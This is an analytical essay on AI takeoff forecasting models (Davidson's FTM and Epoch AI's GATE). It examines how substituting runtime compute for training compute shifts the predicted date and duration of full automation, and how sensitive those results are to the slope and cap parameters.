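Effective compute is too loose a unit to settle the matter. Some algorithms help more at larger scales, so no single multiplier converts physical operations into eFLOP. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. Someone defending a high threshold can also respond to a low FLOP count by assuming faster algorithmic progress. Kaplan believes algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities over the past few years, but some of what he calls progress may be better use of runtime compute. If so, a model that trades training compute against runtime compute would count that part twice.

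Anthropic's disclosure is a better test of the route to automation in takeoff models. In the FTM and GATE, much of the progress comes from bigger physical training runs. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP on a run. GATE caps software efficiency at 10,000 times its 2025 level, so a run of that size could never exceed 10^30 eFLOP. With the default exchange between training and runtime compute, such a run would make about 39% of tasks feasible. Full automation would need another 4 OOMs of training compute, far more than runtime compute could replace. If developers reach full automation with runs this small, GATE's ceiling on software is far too low or its AGI training requirement is far too high.

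The hardware used for a small training run can also be much less than the developer has available at runtime. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was almost $10 billion from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At GATE's 2025 prices, $100 million of hardware could perform 10^26 operations in a year, so a training run of that size accounts for at most about 1% of the quarter's bill. The rest pays for experiments, generating training data, serving customers and other training runs. Davidson's calculation of the surplus starts from the hardware used for a single training run. The hardware for a run of 10^26 FLOP over four months could operate only about 100 AGIs. Anthropic's total hardware could run at least a hundred times as many if the company stopped using it for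 anything else.

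## What the simulations show about sensitivity

Running a takeoff model twice with one input changed shows how strongly the results depend on that input, but not whether the model is right about the world. To test that, *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* proposes starting the FTM in 2012 and comparing its first ten years with what happened. This would be a weak test, because some parameters were probably chosen to fit that decade.

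In Davidson's best-guess scenario, turning on the exchange between training and runtime compute, with everything else unchanged, brings full automation forward by about five years. He gives no matching figure for takeoff duration in his summary, but he ranks the cap seventh among the parameters that matter most for it.

### How much training compute five years represents

A five-year shift is large for a single setting. Davidson estimates that AI's help with research and production brings the date forward by about six years, and that a more aggressive assumption about software progress would bring it forward by two to five years. But the effect is small compared with the overall uncertainty, since the middle 60% of his simulated dates run from 2032 to 2070.

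Davidson's other results imply that the training saving behind the five years is roughly 2.5 OOMs, though he doesn't state a figure. In his scenarios with AGI training requirements of 10^33, 10^36 and 10^39 eFLOP, full automation comes in 2038, 2044 and 2050, so each extra OOM delays it by two years. His two sets of simulations give a similar rate of 1.9 years per OOM, since lowering the median requirement from about 10^36 to about 10^31 eFLOP moves the median date from 2043.3 to 2033.7. The true saving may be a little under 2.5 OOMs, because the scenarios with lower requirements also have narrower effective FLOP gaps, which delay full automation.

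The hardware could support a saving of at most about 2.5 OOMs for the whole economy, and only with a slope of 1 and all of the world's AI compute. At a slope of 2, the limit is 1.7 OOMs, which corresponds to about three and a half years. Some of the five years therefore probably comes from automating software research early, because a given amount of runtime compute achieves more there.

### Why the date moves more than the duration

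If every task has the same slope and cap, and there is enough runtime compute, substituting it for training compute lowers the training requirements for 20% and 100% automation by the same number of OOMs. The gap between them therefore stays the same.

A toy model in a footnote to Open Philanthropy's edition of the summary shows how much AI's help shortens the time to full automation. Let x be the share of tasks that AI can't yet do. Human effort alone reduces x from 1 to 0 at a constant speed, and AI's help multiplies that speed by 1/x. Progress is therefore twice as fast when half the tasks remain and ten times as fast when a tenth remain. Getting from 20% to 100% automation takes 0.8 units of time without AI's help and 0.8² ÷ 2 = 0.32 with it. The ratio is 2.5, the same as in the full simulations.

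Takeoff therefore takes 0.4 times as long as it would with human effort alone:

takeoff duration ≈ 0.4 × gap ÷ growth

date of full automation ≈ today + (AGI training requirement − training saving − gap − largest run so far) ÷ growth + takeoff duration

The compute quantities are in orders of magnitude (OOMs), and growth is the number of OOMs that human effort adds to the largest training run each year. The training saving appears in the formula for the date of full automation but not in the formula for the duration of takeoff. For a gap of 4 OOMs, Davidson's simple estimate is that human effort adds an average of 0.5 OOMs a year. At that rate, a saving of 2.5 OOMs brings full automation forward by five years but leaves the duration of takeoff at 3.2 years.

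The same formulas reproduce another of Davidson's results. Narrowing the gap by 1 OOM shortens takeoff by 0.8 years but delays its start by two years, so full automation comes 1.2 years later. This 2:3 ratio matches his companion post, where full automation comes about three years later when takeoff is two years shorter. The formulas are less accurate for absolute durations. The FTM includes extra bottlenecks, and takeoff in its best-guess scenario lasts about five years with AI's help and 12 without.

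In a full simulation, the exchange can still change the duration indirectly, because the world is different at the earlier date.

Developers can quickly enlarge the biggest training run by giving it a larger share of the world's AI chips, but only until that share reaches a limit. Davidson estimated in 2023 that the share could rise by another 3 to 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs), and that only 1 to 2 OOMs of this room would be left by 2030. Without AI's help, developers with one OOM of room left would take about 7.5 years to cross a gap of 4 OOMs, because the other 3 would come at 0.4 OOMs a year. With two OOMs left, they would take five years. AI's help reduces this difference from 2.5 years to one, so an earlier takeoff could be shorter by up to a year for each OOM of room that developers haven't used.

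The feedback from research probably shortens takeoff too. If runtime compute can replace more training compute in software research than elsewhere, AI will have automated more of its own development by the time it could automate 20% of the economy. Davidson's simulations already account for research being easier to automate, which shortens the median takeoff from about four years to three.

Research returns are also a little better at an earlier date. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, returns to research fall steadily as hardware and software approach their physical limits. If hardware is 6 OOMs from its limit and each doubling of cumulative research doubles performance twice, each doubling of research will double performance only once after hardware has improved by 3 OOMs. But Davidson finds that this decline hardly affects his results if the hardware limit is at least 10^25 FLOP per dollar.

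Runtime compute could make takeoff longer or shorter. Davidson finds that requiring enough of it to replace workers usually changes takeoff duration by less than a year, because runtime compute is rarely scarce. But using more runtime compute to make up for less training compute uses up the surplus, so scarcity becomes more likely. The FTM and GATE differ on when that scarcity starts to limit takeoff.

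In the FTM, with the full report's runtime requirements, the hardware used for a 10^32 eFLOP training run could operate 10 billion copies of an AI that does 20% of tasks. If full automation takes 1 billion AGIs, 20% automation takes about 200 million copies, which leaves a surplus of 1.7 OOMs. At 10^36 eFLOP, the surplus is 3 OOMs. At a slope of 2, runtime compute can replace about 0.6 OOMs of training compute at the start of takeoff and 1 OOM at the end. This narrows the training compute gap between the start and end by 0.4 OOMs, or about four months in the toy model.

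In GATE, the gap widens instead. The minimum runtime requirement rises by 7.2 OOMs between 20% and 100% automation, compared with 2 in the FTM, so the early tasks need little compute even with a large multiplier. With default settings and compute divided evenly between training and runtime, the world can use a saving of about 2.2 OOMs at 20% automation but only about 1.5 at 100%. Whether the exchange shortens or lengthens takeoff therefore depends partly on how steeply runtime requirements rise with difficulty, which neither model establishes well.

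All of these effects on duration look modest. Davidson's two sets of simulations allow a rough comparison, because a lower AGI training requirement resembles a training saving. Reducing the median requirement by about 5 OOMs brings the median date forward by 9.6 years but shortens the median takeoff only from 2.9 years to 1.7. Each OOM therefore shortens takeoff by about three months and brings the date forward by almost two years. Three months probably overstates the effect of a uniform training saving, since the simulations with lower requirements also tend to have narrower gaps.

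### Varying one input at a time

To find out which parameters matter most, Davidson moved each one from its conservative to its aggressive value while holding the others fixed. He lists the most important for takeoff speed in this order:

1. the AGI training requirement
2. the effective FLOP gap
3. the penalty for running research efforts in parallel
4. the returns to software research
5. how much easier AI research is to automate than the rest of the economy
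6. how much the tasks AI can't do hold back research
7. the cap on the exchange between training and runtime compute

The list omits the direction of each effect and its size in years, so sixth and seventh place could be almost equal or far apart. "Aggressive" always refers to a faster takeoff, so the aggressive value of the gap is narrow, even though a narrow gap delays full automation. The cap's effects on research and spending suggest that a higher cap shortens takeoff in the FTM. Epoch AI, which ran the analysis, calls it "superficial".

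A parameter can rank high because changing it strongly affects the FTM's results or because Davidson is very unsure of its value. He considers gaps of 1 to 8 OOMs plausible but expects the exchange to save only 1 to 3 OOMs. If the tested values are similar to these ranges, the gap varies by 7 OOMs and the savings by only 2. Someone who thought the exchange might save anything from 0 to 6 OOMs would probably rank the cap higher, even using the same equations.

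The AGI training requirement ranks first partly because it directly affects how long takeoff lasts. The gap can't be larger than the distance from today's largest training run to AGI, so a low requirement means a narrow gap. A low requirement also leaves more room to increase the share of chips used for training during takeoff. The cap has no direct link to the gap.

The draft's reviewer objected that the analysis measures each parameter's effect only with the others at their default values, although the effect may depend on those values. If the defaults are unrepresentative, the ranking is misleading.

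The cap is a good example. Suppose the slope is 1, full automation takes the output of 1 billion AGIs, and developers have as much hardware for running AI as they used in a four-month training run. The saving is then the smaller of what the cap allows and what the hardware allows. The table shows what happens when the saving the cap allows rises from 1 OOM to 3.

| AGI training requirement (eFLOP) | Saving the hardware allows (OOMs) | Saving with a limit of 1 OOM | Saving with a limit of 3 OOMs | Change in date at 0.5 OOMs a year |
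|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | None |
| 10^36 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 years |
| 10^39 | 3.5 | 1 | 3 | 4 years |

Changing the cap doesn't affect when the economy is fully automated if AGI takes 10^33 eFLOP, but the same change moves full automation by four years if AGI takes 10^39. An analysis that holds the requirement at 10^36 produces only the middle row and misses this difference. These figures exclude software research, where the cap matters even when the requirement is low.

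As a remedy, the reviewer suggested that Davidson average each parameter's effect over many values of the others, and do the same for the product of every pair of parameters. The reviewer also suggested calculating how strongly each parameter correlates with the date and the duration across all 10,000 simulations.

Averaging would address the objection most directly. The correlations are easier to obtain but harder to interpret, because Davidson deliberately links some inputs. In his simulations, a high AGI training requirement tends to come with a wide gap and slower growth in investment. A parameter could therefore correlate with takeoff duration mainly because it is linked to other inputs that affect duration. Davidson thinks he made these links too strong.

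Davidson redraws the parameters whenever they imply that AI can already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. A generous exchange between training and runtime compute makes today's models look more capable, so if this check includes the exchange, it will reject some combinations of a low gap threshold and a high cap. The remaining simulations would then understate how much the cap could matter.

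The seventh-place ranking is consistent with the reviewer's statement that the FTM's outputs are "so sensitive" to the exchange. The reviewer wanted Davidson to turn the exchange on, which changes the training saving from zero to roughly 2.5 OOMs. The ranking compares two values of the cap, presumably with the exchange on in both. The reviewer's remark also covers all the outputs, including the date, whereas the ranking covers only takeoff speed, which a uniform saving barely affects. The equal-shift argument predicts both a five-year change in the date and a modest effect on duration.

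### The slope and the cap in GATE

In *GATE*, the saving in the training compute needed to make tasks feasible is 2.5 OOMs by default and runs from 0.75 to 7 OOMs across Epoch AI's ranges for the slope and the cap. These figures are calculated from the model's equations. Getting dates would require new runs of the model, which anyone can do in Epoch AI's online sandbox.

The two parameters also interact strongly here. Raising the cap from 10^3 to 10^7 increases the saving by 4 OOMs at a slope of 1, 2 OOMs at the default slope of 2, and only 1 OOM at a slope of 4. Varying the slope from 1 to 4 at the default cap changes the saving by 3.75 OOMs, so the slope matters more than the cap over the ranges Epoch AI considers plausible.

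A steeper slope also reduces the largest training shortfall that runtime compute can cover, and it increases the compute needed for every task that still has a shortfall. The table shows the runtime compute a task needs, as a multiple of the minimum, at the default cap of 100,000.

| Shortfall in training compute | Slope 1 | Slope 2 | Slope 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 | 10 | 100 |
| 10 times | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
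| 100 times | 100 | 10,000 | Not feasible |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 | Not feasible | Not feasible |

Raising the cap to 10^7 changes only one cell. At a slope of 2, a task with a 1,000-fold shortfall becomes feasible, but it needs a million times the minimum runtime compute. The higher cap adds one order of magnitude to the saving, which makes another 15% of tasks feasible while automation is spreading. All of these extra tasks need more than 100,000 times their minimum runtime compute when they first become feasible.

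That makes the cap nearly irrelevant to full automation when there must also be enough runtime compute to replace the workforce. At the default slope, if training and runtime get equal shares, the available compute limits the usable saving in training compute to about 1.5 OOMs. That saving takes 1,000 times the minimum runtime compute, which is the bottom of Epoch AI's range for the cap. Raising the cap from 1,000 to 10^7 barely changes the date when there is enough compute for full automation.

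The same calculation gives a usable saving of about 2.2 OOMs at a slope of 1 and about 1 OOM at a slope of 4. The lowest cap binds only at a slope of 4, where it reduces the saving to 0.75 OOMs. The range therefore narrows from 0.75–7 OOMs to 0.75–2.2 OOMs. A planner who gave more of the compute to runtime could get a slightly larger saving, but still far less than 7 OOMs.

The full range still applies to GATE's headline measure, the share of tasks that AI could feasibly automate, and it is nearly as wide as the range for the AGI training requirement. But raising that requirement from 10^33 to 10^41 eFLOP also widens the gap between the start of automation and full automation from 4 to 8.4 orders of magnitude, whereas changing the slope or the cap moves both points together.

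Changes in the dates are harder to predict in GATE than in the FTM because GATE's planner takes the future into account when choosing how much to invest. If a higher cap makes automation feasible sooner, investment pays off sooner, so the planner may spend more from the start and increase growth as well. The dates could then shift by more than the saving in training compute alone implies. The cost of expanding chip production quickly would reduce this effect.

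GATE has an option that makes the planner uncertain about how much compute automation takes, with beliefs that update as results come in. With this option on, the exchange should affect early investment less, because the planner doesn't know in advance that automation will need a smaller training run. A modeller could measure the effect of the exchange on dates by comparing runs with a cap of 1 to runs with the default cap, with the option on and off. Testing several slopes at each cap would also show how slope and cap interact, which a one-at-a-time analysis misses.

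### Converting OOMs into years

Dividing a training saving by the growth rate of effective training compute gives a rough change in the date. The table uses two growth rates: Davidson's average of 0.5 OOMs a year for human effort alone, and the twelvefold annual growth (1.08 OOMs a year) in the early 2025 update of the FTM's inputs. All the results come from this division and are not outputs of either model.

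| Training saving | OOMs | Years at 0.5 OOMs a year | Years at twelvefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATE, least favourable settings | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Davidson, low end | 1 | 2 | 0.9 |
| GATE default, with enough runtime compute for the workforce | 1.5 | 3 | 1.4 |
| GATE default, feasibility only | 2.5 | 5 | 2.3 |
| Davidson, high end | 3 | 6 | 2.8 |
| GATE, most favourable settings, feasibility only | 7 | 14 | 6.5 |

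The five years in the fourth row match the shift Davidson reports, which suggests that 0.5 OOMs a year is about right for the FTM's original inputs. With twelvefold growth, every saving is worth less than half as many years, because developers would soon have done the larger training run anyway.

Assuming a constant growth rate is reasonable for a saving that applies to all tasks, because the years it removes mostly come before takeoff, but it would be badly wrong for a saving on the hardest tasks alone. In Davidson's median results, hardware and software each double about every three years ten years before full automation, which together adds 0.2 OOMs of effective compute a year. They add 0.5 OOMs a year two years before full automation, and 2.5 one year before. Replacing 2.5 OOMs of training compute with runtime compute on every task brings full automation forward by five years, but doing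 so only at the very end would bring it forward by about a year at most.

The updated inputs also reduce the saving itself, because their lower AGI training requirement leaves little spare hardware. For the whole economy, the 0.15 OOMs still possible at a slope of 1 equal seven weeks of growth at twelvefold a year. For software research, the 1.7 to 2.5 OOMs equal about 1.6 to 2.3 years, minus any part of the saving that the fitted requirement already includes.
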